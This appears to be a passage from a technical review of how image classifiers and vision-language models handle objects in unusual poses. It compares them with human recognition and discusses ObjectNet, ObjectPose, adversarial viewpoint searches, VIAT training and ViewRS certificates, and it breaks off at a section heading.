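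People may need the time for several reasons. For roughly the first 80 ms, signals from the eye pass mostly forward through the visual system. After that, later stages also send signals back to earlier ones, and the checkerboard may have cut off this feedback in the 40 ms test. With more time, people can also move their eyes over the object. Recordings from monkeys fit the idea that recognition happens in stages. Ratan Murty and Arun (2015), in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, found that neurons in a late visual area respond at first to the particular view and only later to the object's identity, whatever the view. The five classifiers have no equivalent of this extra processing because they perform the same fixed series of steps on every picture.

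How people compare with networks thus depends on how long people can look. After a 40 ms glance, people and networks perform about equally well on rotated objects. Unlimited time is the better standard for deciding whether a label is valid, because the picture only needs to contain enough information to identify the object, however long that takes.

### Canonical views

People recognise familiar objects more easily from some views than from others. Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the term "canonical" for the easier views in 1981. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) reports four experiments with 15 familiar objects. People ranked 12 photographs of each object taken from different sides, described the view they imagined on hearing the object's name, and photographed the object from the side they preferred. They chose much the same views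 in all three tasks, usually oblique ones that show several surfaces. In the fourth experiment, people named objects faster when the view was more canonical.

In the photography task, the sides that people preferred to photograph were also the easiest to recognise, which suggests one source of the skew in collections such as ImageNet.

Familiarity is only one reason a view is easy to recognise. Blanz and colleagues also mention how people use the object, how many of its features are hidden, and whether a slight turn would change the picture drastically. They cite an experiment by Edelman and Bülthoff in which people watched unfamiliar objects, such as bent paper clips, turn through a wide range of views. People then recognised some views faster and more accurately than others, although they had seen all of them equally often. The differences shrank in a second session. Madan and colleagues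 created a rough parallel by making every pose equally likely in their training set, and one should not expect every view to be equally easy there either.

### The dispute over viewpoint

Psychologists disagreed for years about how people recognise an object from an unfamiliar side. Irving Biederman argued that people perceive an object as an arrangement of simple parts called geons, such as a cylinder on top of a wedge. People can tell whether a part is straight or curved when viewing it from almost any direction, so the description stays the same as the object turns, and turning it should make people only slightly slower or less accurate.

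Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff argued that recognition often depends on viewpoint. In *Rotating objects to recognize them*, Tarr (1995) argues that people store several views of each object and mentally transform a new view to match the nearest stored one. This takes longer and fails more often the further the new view is from the stored one. Tarr cites an experiment by Jolicoeur in which people took longer to name drawings of objects the further the drawings were turned from upright. The effect diminished with practice, as expected if people were storing the new views, although Tarr notes that they could also have been learning features that don't depend on orientation.

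Biederman and Gerhardstein found that people named drawings of common objects about as fast after a change of viewpoint. Tarr and Bülthoff replied that people already know common objects from many sides, and that in experiments with only a few objects they can learn which part to look for. In response, Biederman and Bar used new objects, showed each sequence of pictures only once, and asked people whether two pictures showed the same object. *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* (Biederman, 2001) reports that an average rotation of 57 degrees raised the error rate by 2% when the objects differed in the type of one part, and by 44% when they differed only in a measurement, such as the length of a part.

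The choice of objects explains much of the disagreement about whether recognition depends on viewpoint. *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task* (Tjan and Legge, 1998) reports that recognition did not depend on viewpoint for drawings of objects made of geons, but did for wire shapes, faces and several other kinds of object. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow, 2023) describes a consensus that recognition depends partly on viewpoint.

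Neither theory gives a reason to think people would fail to recognise a bus on its roof, given time to look. They differ over how much the rotation slows people down. Both sides also accept that hidden parts can make recognition harder. Biederman writes that a rotation which hides or reveals parts changes an object's description, and Tarr and Bülthoff, in a paper with Blanz, write that hiding crucial features may leave too little information for recognition.

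Tarr's theory and the data-gap account of network failures both predict more errors as views become less familiar. Yet people recognised nearly all of the rotated objects in the two-choice test, including those that EfficientNet got wrong. If people do this by transforming stored views, they can evidently handle larger departures from familiar views than the five classifiers can.

### What the searches checked

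Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the images they found as recognisable to people. The "visual Turing test" they mention assessed whether a render could pass for a photograph, not which object it showed. Ollikka and colleagues say that the earlier pose studies they cite, including those by Alcorn, Madan, and Abbas and Deny, lack a direct comparison with human vision. Hamdi and Ghanem did ask people in their laboratory about one object, the teapot.

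ViewFool and AdvDreamer rely on limits to the range of poses, which exclude many strange views but don't guarantee that any particular picture is clear. Both programs can still produce end-on views of long objects, for example. AdvDreamer's realism filter would not remove these views, since a realistic picture of a hammerhead from behind would pass.

The range of poses used by Alcorn and colleagues is harder to defend, because it includes objects that are tiny or partly outside the frame. Ollikka and colleagues tested only rotation, so people's 98.9% accuracy cannot be assumed for the poses behind the 97% figure. Inception-v3 nearly always recognised soccer balls in the same range, but this is only weak evidence that other objects are recognisable there. A soccer ball has the same pattern all over, so a fragment of one is easier to identify than a fragment of a bus.

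The closest evidence on the untextured objects used by Madan and colleagues comes from *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The study tested more than 500 people with sets of three pictures, two of which showed the same object from different viewpoints. In one version of the task, people had to pick out the third picture. Some sets used untextured ShapeNet objects seen from random directions, with both objects from the same category. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, people averaged 0.78 over all the sets, and the best model averaged 0.44. People can therefore get a good deal of information about shape from such pictures. However, matching two views of a chair is a different task from naming it, and people's average was as low as 0.40 in some conditions.

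A more direct check would be to show people the pictures found by a search, mixed with pictures of the same objects in random poses, and ask them to name each object in their own words. Researchers could then count a classifier's answer as an error only where most people name the object correctly, and measure how far the search's success rate falls.

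## Whether larger training sets and newer models close the gap

Inception-v3, the network behind the 97% figure, was trained on about 1.3 million photographs. Later models have been trained on hundreds of millions or billions, which probably include some overturned vehicles and furniture. If gaps in the training data cause pose failures, these models should make fewer errors. On average they do, but they also differ from older networks in size and training method, so the extra photographs may not account for all of the improvement.

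### ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much classifiers depend on objects being photographed in the usual way. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and collected 50,000 usable pictures in 313 classes. For each picture, an app assigned one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations of the object, and one of three camera positions (above, to the side, or at 45 degrees). The app showed the rotation as an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and laid the box over the phone's camera view so that people could line up the object. It did not show an example of the object, because an example might have influenced which chair or teapot people chose.

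The researchers tested six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs of those classes. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people identified the objects in each scene with about 95% accuracy.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three things they varied. For ResNet-152, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst settings was 20 points for rotation, 15 for viewpoint, and 15 for background. These differences are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 164 pictures, or 55 per viewpoint. If viewpoint had no effect and ResNet-152 had a 29% chance of classifying each picture correctly, the best of the three viewpoints would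 still beat the worst by about 10 points by chance. With four backgrounds, chance would produce a difference of nearly 15 points.

Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs raised its accuracy on the classes shared with ImageNet to 39% with eight photographs per class and 50% with 64. The rest of the network stayed the same, so this experiment tested only how well the features it had learned from ImageNet could be used to classify ObjectNet photographs.

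### Cropping out the clutter

ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to show the object among other things. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 pictures in the shared classes and gave six classifiers only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole pictures. One classifier's accuracy on bananas went from 26.88% to 70.3%.

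Cropping recovered 10 to 15 points of the loss when measured against the original scores from Barbu and colleagues, a smaller gain than against Borji's own scores on whole pictures. His scores were lower than theirs, possibly because he didn't average over several altered copies of each picture. Borji estimates that adding even 25 points to their best results would not close the gap with ImageNet.

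Cropping removes other objects and enlarges the one that remains, so it's unclear which change helped. Either way, a good part of the original drop wasn't caused by pose. Borji also found many pictures that he thought people would struggle to recognise.

### Why ObjectNet cannot isolate pose

When ObjectNet shows an object in an unusual pose, it has no matching picture of that object in its usual pose in the same place, so a classifier that fails on a toppled chair in someone's bathroom may be failing because of the pose, the bathroom, the lighting or an unusual chair. The random settings should balance out some of these influences, but only imperfectly. Workers could match the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are harder to prop up than others, so the actual poses still differ between classes.

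The labels for rotation and viewpoint also overlap. A chair lying on its back and photographed from above shows the same side as an upright chair photographed from the front.

### How ObjectNet scores have risen

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) comes close to testing the effect of extra data alone, because it trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on three successively larger collections, from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs to about 300 million. Accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% and then 37.6% on ObjectNet, and from 35.1% to 41.6% and then 42.5% on Borji's cropped pictures. For a network of this size, more than 200 times as many photographs therefore added about seven points on each test.

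Much larger gains came later. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of image encoders from Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. The encoders choose a label by matching the picture to text, without training on ObjectNet. The table compares them with two other families. Researchers usually report scores on the 113 shared classes.

| Model | Parameters | Picture width in pixels | Shared classes (113) | All classes (313) |
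|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 384 | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 224 | 80.6% | 67.2% |

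The largest Perception Encoder scores 85.4% on ImageNet's validation photographs, so the old gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet has disappeared on the 113 classes they share. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds. Accuracy on all 313 ObjectNet classes is about nine points lower, and the paper argues that the 113-class version favors models that do well on ImageNet's particular categories.

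The three Perception Encoders were trained on the same images, so extra training images can't explain why the largest scored 16 points higher than the smallest on the shared classes. The larger encoders also take higher-resolution images as input, which should help with a small object in a cluttered room whatever its pose. InternVL-C has the most parameters in the table but takes images only 224 pixels wide, and it did worse than some much smaller models.

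Training on 22 million videos raised the largest encoder's ObjectNet score from 87.1% to 88.2%, and its ImageNet score by only 0.2 points. Videos often show an object from several sides, which may be why they helped more on ObjectNet, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### ObjectPose and its 38 networks

Rendered objects avoid most of ObjectNet's problems. Abbas and Deny used the method of Alcorn and colleagues to make ObjectPose, a set of images of 17 objects, including a forklift, a rocking chair and a tank. They placed each object upright, then turned it through a full circle in steps of two degrees. They made three such turns per object, each on three backgrounds (two suitable photographs and plain grey), which gives

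17 × 3 × 3 × 180 = 27,540 images.

The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the comparison. The researchers left out turns that produce ordinary views, such as a truck facing another way. They also chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. A failure on a tilted object is therefore unlikely to come from a poor 3D model, but these 17 objects may not be typical of their classes.

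All 38 networks were less accurate on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. Networks trained only on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes did worst as a group. Those trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures did better, and the best networks were trained on 300 million or more. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which Ollikka and colleagues later used to choose their test pictures, had the smallest drop in accuracy.

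Other design choices mattered much less. Transformers did not clearly outperform convolutional networks, nor did networks trained without labels clearly outperform those trained with them. CLIP did worse than expected for a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Of the networks with very large training sets, it was also the only one not trained further on ImageNet's classes. Descriptions such as "an upside-down forklift" improved its accuracy slightly.

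### Quarter turns and backgrounds

Accuracy was lowest when an object had turned by about 90 degrees, and recovered somewhat as the rotation approached 180. A likely reason is that a half turn often leaves an object's outline much the same but upside down, while a quarter turn may show the camera its top, underside or one end. This would fit Cooper and colleagues' finding that networks generalise best to orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the picture.

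However, Abbas and Deny found that rotating the object within the picture was nearly as harmful for most networks as turning it in depth. Hidden sides and unfamiliar parts can't explain the errors from rotation within the picture, since the same side of the object still faces the camera.

When an object was rotated within the picture, weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, but the best networks did better if the background rotated too. Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks use the upright background as a clue, while the best networks are sensitive to the mismatch between the object and its surroundings. The best networks were also the only ones to improve when plain grey replaced the photographic backgrounds, so tests with photographic backgrounds may slightly overstate the effect of pose on them.

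### Rotation and size together

Turning an object about all three axes at once lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than turning it about one. Also making the object smaller brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points compared with upright objects. Even Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 fell to 75% accuracy.

A simple rule predicted most of these results:

P(correct when rotated and small) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small).

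If rotation and small size cause errors independently, a network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 70% of the time on small ones should be right 56% of the time on objects that are both. Five independent changes that each leave 90% accuracy would together leave 59%. So a network can look fairly robust in tests that change one thing at a time and still fail often when several things change at once, as they did in the random poses of Alcorn and colleagues.

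Some of the added loss may not reflect a weakness in the networks. Abbas and Deny shrank the objects to nearly the smallest size at which they could still recognise them themselves. At that size, an object that is recognisable when upright may be impossible to recognise when turned.

### A smaller drop on real objects

Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on about 10,000 frames from the CO3D videos, which people filmed while walking around everyday objects. For comparison, they used photographs of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2, a newer set taken mostly from the usual side. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower on CO3D. Four networks with very large training sets, including two versions of CLIP, did almost equally well on both.

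The choice of views probably explains most of the difference from ObjectPose. Someone who walks around a bench photographs its front, sides and back, but doesn't turn it over. A 5.2-point gap between two collections could easily come from something other than viewpoint, such as lighting, motion blur or the particular objects. The average network lost twice as much, 10.4 points, between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although both mostly show objects in their usual poses.

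The CO3D result is the more relevant of the two for a classifier that only has to recognise upright objects from different sides, but it provides little evidence about overturned objects.

### Why the credit is hard to assign

The networks in ObjectPose with the largest training sets also tend to be large, and some of them learned from heavily distorted pictures. In Noisy Student training, for example, one network labels a vast number of unlabelled pictures, and a second network trains on those labels and randomly altered versions of the pictures, with changes that include rotations and shears.

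| Network | Training pictures | Parameters | Changes to the training pictures | Result on unusual poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | 480 million | Many, including rotations and shears | Best of all 38 |
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million | 66 million | Many, including rotations and shears | Similar to many networks with smaller training sets |
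| SWAG | 3.6 billion | More than 480 million in the largest | Cropping and flipping only | Among the best, but below EfficientNet-L2 |

EfficientNet-B7's results show that a large training set helps little if the network is too small to learn from it. The largest SWAG network has more parameters than EfficientNet-L2 and was trained on 12 times as many images, but it didn't outperform it. Abbas and Deny think the rotations and shears in EfficientNet-L2's Noisy Student training may be the reason. But the two networks also differ in architecture, image source and labeling method, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

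A large training set may still contain few unusual views. SWAG learned from Instagram photographs, which presumably show most things the right way up, as photographs elsewhere do. A fair test of the data-gap account would vary only the share of unusual poses and keep the network, the training procedure and the total number of pictures the same. None of the comparisons between the 38 networks does this.

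### Recognition tests from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, the best-known models in earlier pose tests, are no longer current. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 nearly matched people on randomly rotated objects, so a large model can do well on such pictures, though not every later model necessarily does.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares versions of CLIP and SigLIP on *COVAR*, a set of pictures with controlled changes to viewpoint, size and orientation. Changes of viewpoint and size reduced accuracy most, while rotating the whole picture reduced it little. ViT-L/14, a fairly large version of CLIP, got only 30.3% right after a change of viewpoint. Larger models did better throughout, with one scoring 57.4% on rotated pictures and a much smaller one 30.1%, but model size alone did not guarantee robustness.

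The share of errors that the researchers trace to the background hardly changed with viewpoint, so misleading surroundings probably don't explain the drop. However, the test requires models to tell similar categories apart. Mistaking a chimpanzee for a similar animal is a milder error than mistaking a bus for a punching bag, and could be hard to avoid when the pose hides the animal's face.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They altered flat pictures in 133 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and flips, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about them. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, flipping the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other kinds of change at their strongest setting. The researchers conclude that the models are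 strongly biased toward upright pictures.

*VLM-RobustBench* doesn't test 3D poses, because flipping a picture doesn't reveal a new side of an object. Some of the errors on flipped pictures may not be recognition failures, since flipping can make writing unreadable or change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another.

### Knowing the object and knowing its pose

Many recent benchmarks with "pose" or "rotation" in their descriptions test whether a model can identify how an object is turned, not whether it can recognise the object. A model may recognise a chair but fail to identify which way it faces, or detect that an object has turned without recognising it.

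In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 vision-language models were right 87.8% of the time on average when asked whether an object had rotated between two pictures. When asked how the rotation compared with 90 degrees, they were right only 37.9% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people were right 93.3% of the time. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) similarly found that models could often recognise a rotated picture but did not reliably predict what an upright picture would look like upside down.

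*Ultimate3D* (2026) also tests whether models, including Claude Opus 4.7, can name an object's orientation and the camera's viewpoint. It notes that the pictures used to train such models mostly show objects from the front, the side or above. This supports the claim that unusual views are rare in training data, but errors in naming a viewpoint are not evidence that a model would misidentify the object.

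In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) studied the features inside 31 image encoders. They rendered each of 125 objects in 162 known orientations, then took another picture of the object and ranked the renders by how similar their features were to that picture's features. An encoder scores well if the top-ranked renders show nearly the same pose as the picture. An encoder's size was a poor predictor of its score. On real photographs, an encoder with 21 million parameters beat one with 1.1 billion.

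A high score on this test may not help a model name objects. A classifier needs to give a mug the same label from every side, and an encoder could do that by discarding information about pose. Such an encoder would score low on *PoseBench* even if it never mistook a mug for anything else.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing recognition in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*. They stored features from labelled pictures of 15 kinds of object, such as sofas and sinks, then labelled each small patch of a new picture according to the most similar stored patches. In the hardest version, the stored pictures were taken from one direction and the new ones from up to 90 degrees away.

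The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area, so 1 is perfect. DINOv3, the best of seven encoders, scored 0.809 when the stored pictures covered four directions and 0.773 when they covered one. Another encoder, TIPS, fell from 0.667 to 0.462. All seven scored lower as the angle increased, and their scores fell fastest at the start.

The encoders ranked differently than on ObjectNet. A small version of SigLIP 2 came last in the easiest setting, although the largest version is among the best on ObjectNet. An encoder can evidently identify the object in a picture without labelling every patch correctly. The objects in this test stayed upright, so the results don't extend to overturned ones.

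### Late-2026 models and searches for the worst case

Results for the newest models come mainly from other visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested several of them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, folding and 3D views. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of the standard puzzles and 80.6% of the non-standard ones. Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3% and 48.7%. These models can reason about shapes to a considerable degree, but the puzzles don't require them to name an object in an odd pose.

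*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) is the closest thing to a pose search on 2026 models. It searches computer-generated scenes for those on which a model does worst, and it found severe failures in every model it targeted. One was SAM 3, which marks the parts of a picture that match a word, in this case "chair". Others estimated the direction of surfaces or the posture of a human body. In the simpler chair scenes, the worst cases were also hard for people to make out, but among the more complex scenes, SAM 3 failed on ones that looked easier. Marking a chair's outline is harder than naming the chair, so these failures don't show that a classifier would give the wrong label.

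As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an adversarial pose search against GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. The original ImageNet-V and MM3DTBench scores are for models from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how robust these newer models are. High accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show this either, since OpenCLIP had it and was still vulnerable to AdvDreamer.

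## Training on the poses and viewpoints that fail

The data-gap account predicts that adding the missing views to the training set will fix the errors, even on new objects of the same kind. Retraining a classifier on the poses that cause errors is a direct test of this prediction.

### Retraining AlexNet on 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet. For each of their 30 objects, they collected 1,350 pictures of poses that had caused errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. They trained the network on ImageNet plus 1,300 of these pictures per object. Then they tested it on a million random poses of each object, and on random poses of seven new objects from seven of the same classes. The table gives median results for this network and an ordinary AlexNet.

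| | Ordinary AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with confidence above 0.7, new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The retrained network classified 56.5% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, about the same as a standard AlexNet, so the extra training did no obvious harm. But the training hardly helped with new objects, which seems to be evidence against the idea that gaps in the training data cause the failures.

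The design of the test makes this conclusion doubtful. Alcorn and colleagues put the new pictures in 30 extra classes, one per object, rather than in ImageNet's existing classes, and accepted either the old label or the new one as correct. They therefore never trained the network to treat an overturned bus and an upright bus as the same kind of thing. The new pictures also had a plain grey background, and the researchers suspect that the network used it to tell the new classes from ImageNet's. It could then have separated the 30 objects by colour or texture without learning much about their shapes. The retrained AlexNet was right 10.8% of the time on the median new object, while a network that guessed among the 30 new classes whenever it saw a grey background would be right 3.3% of the time.

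Thirty objects were probably too few, because each class had only one. A network with a single bus to learn from can't separate the features that all buses share from those specific to that bus. Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more objects might help, but they knew of no large public collection of 3D models realistic enough to use.

Training on more objects may not fully solve the problem. In experiments by Cooper and colleagues, training on up to 40 of the 50 objects in every orientation helped with the other objects only in orientations that resemble a familiar view rotated within the picture.

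### The objective of VIAT

In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built IM3D, a collection of 1,000 synthetic objects with ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), adapts a standard defence against pixel attacks. A search finds viewpoints that mislead the current network, the network trains on them with the correct labels, and the search is repeated to find new ones.

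In mathematical terms, VIAT looks for the network weights W that solve

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[L(f_W(R(v)), yᵢ)] + λ H(pᵢ) }.

Here i runs over the training objects, yᵢ is the correct label for object i, and pᵢ is a probability distribution over its viewpoints v. The part in braces is ViewFool's objective, the average loss plus a reward for a wide spread of viewpoints. The inner search maximizes this objective, and training then changes the weights to reduce the loss at the viewpoints found.

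The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit a fast NeRF to pictures of each object taken from the upper hemisphere.
2. Search for misleading viewpoints of every object, with 50 updates per object.
3. Draw viewpoints from the resulting distributions, render them, and mix the renders with ordinary ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
4. Train the classifier on the mixture.
5. Pick one object per class at random, update its distribution with ten more search steps, and return to step 3.

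After ordinary training on photographs of the 100 classes, the classifier goes through 60 rounds of this. Updating only one object per class in each round saves a great deal of time, but each object is updated only about once every nine rounds, so many of the viewpoints come from a search against an earlier version of the network. Ruan and colleagues argue that the distributions are wide enough to stay useful for several rounds.

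### GMVFool and shared viewpoints

ViewFool would be a poor choice for the inner search because it usually finds one cluster of misleading viewpoints per run, and the network could learn to handle that cluster while still failing elsewhere. VIAT uses a new search, GMVFool, which describes the viewpoints with a mixture of K Gaussians:

p(u) = Σₖ ωₖ N(u; μₖ, σₖ²).

To sample a viewpoint, the program picks cluster k with probability ωₖ, draws six numbers u from that cluster, and converts them to a permitted viewpoint with the same tanh formula as ViewFool. It updates the weights, means and spreads with search gradients, using 100 samples at a time. VIAT uses 15 clusters. If an object has fewer misleading regions than that, some clusters overlap or lose their weight.

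With five clusters, GMVFool's viewpoints misled ResNet-50 91.56% of the time, about as often as ViewFool's (91.50%), but covered a much wider range. Random search succeeded 64.12% of the time. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the extended version of the VIAT paper, reports that GMVFool takes about 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool on the same graphics card. Most of the speedup probably comes from Instant-NGP, a kind of NeRF that stores much of the scene in lookup tables and so needs less computation for each point.

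As training went on, the viewpoint distributions narrowed and the network began to overfit to them. Ruan and colleagues had noticed that objects of the same class tend to have similar misleading viewpoints, which they illustrate with maps of four sofas. So about half the time, their program renders an object from a viewpoint drawn from the distribution of another object in its class. A sofa, for example, also appears from angles at which the network failed on a different sofa.

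### Results on held-out objects

Ruan and colleagues compared VIAT with simpler ways of adding rendered images. One used viewpoints that are common in ImageNet, and another used random viewpoints. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 100 classes and on viewpoints found by GMVFool, apparently for the 100 held-out objects.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
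|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| Usual viewpoints added | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| Random viewpoints added | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT with ViewFool | 85.66% | 58.75% | 92.70% | 82.03% |
| VIAT with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Unlike Alcorn and colleagues' AlexNet, these networks improved a great deal on new objects. On ordinary photographs, ViT-B/16 lost only 0.32 percentage points of accuracy and ResNet-50 lost none.

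Some of the improvement has little to do with unusual viewpoints. Training on renders from the usual viewpoints alone raised accuracy by 10 points for ResNet-50 and 17 for ViT-B/16, probably because the networks became used to rendered images or saw more examples of each class. Random viewpoints added another 14 and 21 points. This is what the data-gap account predicts, since a wider range of views helped with objects the networks had never seen.

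Searching for the worst viewpoints added a further 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16. Gaps in the training data make this gain harder to explain, because random viewpoints from the same range should fill the same gaps. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern with rotated and shifted photographs.

A defender of the account could reply that the random views were too sparse. The 100 classes have roughly 130,000 photographs in ImageNet, so one render for every 32 photographs gives about 4,000 renders per round if each round uses all the photographs. That is four or five renders per object each round, or about 270 per object over the whole training. If the random baseline used the same ratio, the search may simply have put a limited number of renders where they helped the network most. Repeating the comparison with many more random views would show whether the 26-point gap closes.

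After VIAT, ResNet-50 still misclassified about 40% of the GMVFool images, even though it trained on the same objects as ViT-B/16. Part of the gap between the two models existed before the retraining. Searching for viewpoints at all mattered much more than which search was used, since GMVFool's mixture beat ViewFool's single cluster by only about one point in the table. The mixture's lead was larger against viewpoints found by ViewFool, at 4.7 points for ResNet-50 and 3.3 for ViT-B/16.

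The main text doesn't make clear whether the researchers reran the searches on each retrained network. If they reused viewpoints that had misled the original networks, the test may have missed other weak viewpoints in the retrained ones. The training also used only pictures from the upper hemisphere, so even a perfect score would not mean that the network could recognise a bus from below.

### ImageNet-V+ and real photographs

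Ruan and colleagues also used GMVFool to make ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 images of the IM3D objects from viewpoints that mislead ViT-B/16. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers, a very large transformer, scored 29.37% on it. After VIAT, ViT-B/16's score rose from 11.80% to 75.49% and ResNet-50's from 15.74% to 31.28%. Swin-B's score rose from 24.00% to 79.25%, the highest result.

These scores overstate how well the networks handle new objects. The images show all 1,000 IM3D objects, and VIAT apparently trained on 900 of them. ImageNet-V, which uses the earlier set of 100 objects, is a better test, and the improvement was smaller there. The next table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V and four other collections, counting only the classes in the training set.

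| Collection | Photographs only | Random viewpoints added | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |

MIRO has views from all around each object, while CO3D and OOWL cover a narrower range, so the larger gain on MIRO suggests that the network learned something about viewpoint. The gain on ObjectNet was 1.5 points. It was just as large on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other depictions of objects, where style is the main difficulty. Longer or more varied training could produce gains of this size by improving the network generally.

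On Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, VIAT raised accuracy by between 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 points for cameras. This shows that the training does no harm on real objects, but most people film a shoe or a chair from fairly ordinary angles, so the videos leave little room for improvement and aren't a strong test of VIAT's effect on difficult views.

### What the ViewRS certificate guarantees

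A search that finds no errors doesn't prove that none exist. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* therefore adds ViewRS, a method that guarantees a constant label over a small range of viewpoints. It uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier with an average of its answers under random noise. Here the noise changes the viewpoint:

g(v) = E[f(R(v + ε))], where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of the six parameters.

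Suppose the smoothed classifier g gives its first choice a probability p_A and its second choice p_B. Its first choice then stays the same for every change of viewpoint whose total size is at most

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the point on the bell curve with a share p below it. The intuition is that a small shift of v moves the whole cloud of sampled viewpoints only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was and the average can't change much.

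The paper sets σ to 0.1 and measures each parameter relative to its permitted range. A change of 0.1 corresponds to 18 degrees of yaw, 3 degrees of pitch, 7 degrees of roll, or a small shift. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, r is 0.128, which allows about 23 degrees of yaw if nothing else changes. The limit r applies to the square root of the sum of the squares of all six changes, so a camera that also tilts and moves closer can turn less.

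VIAT raised the average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. The share of objects with a correct certified label rose from 41% to 77% for ResNet-50 and from 78% to 94% for ViT-B/16. All the certificates start from an ordinary viewpoint, so they cover only nearby views and leave out most of the viewpoints that GMVFool finds.

More robust networks couldn't have extended the certificates much further. The program estimates p_A from 1,000 renders and allows a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if the network gave all 1,000 the same label, the lower bound on p_A would be only 0.993, which limits the radius to about 0.25. That is 44 degrees of yaw or 7 degrees of pitch. Certifying larger changes would require more renders or a larger σ, and a larger σ makes it harder for the network to label the renders consistently.

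The guarantee is also about the images R(v) that the NeRF renders, so it carries over to photographs only if the NeRF matches the real object closely enough. It applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many renders of the object for each prediction. A car with one picture of a bus and no NeRF of it would use the original classifier, which has no guarantee.

### Omniview-Tuning

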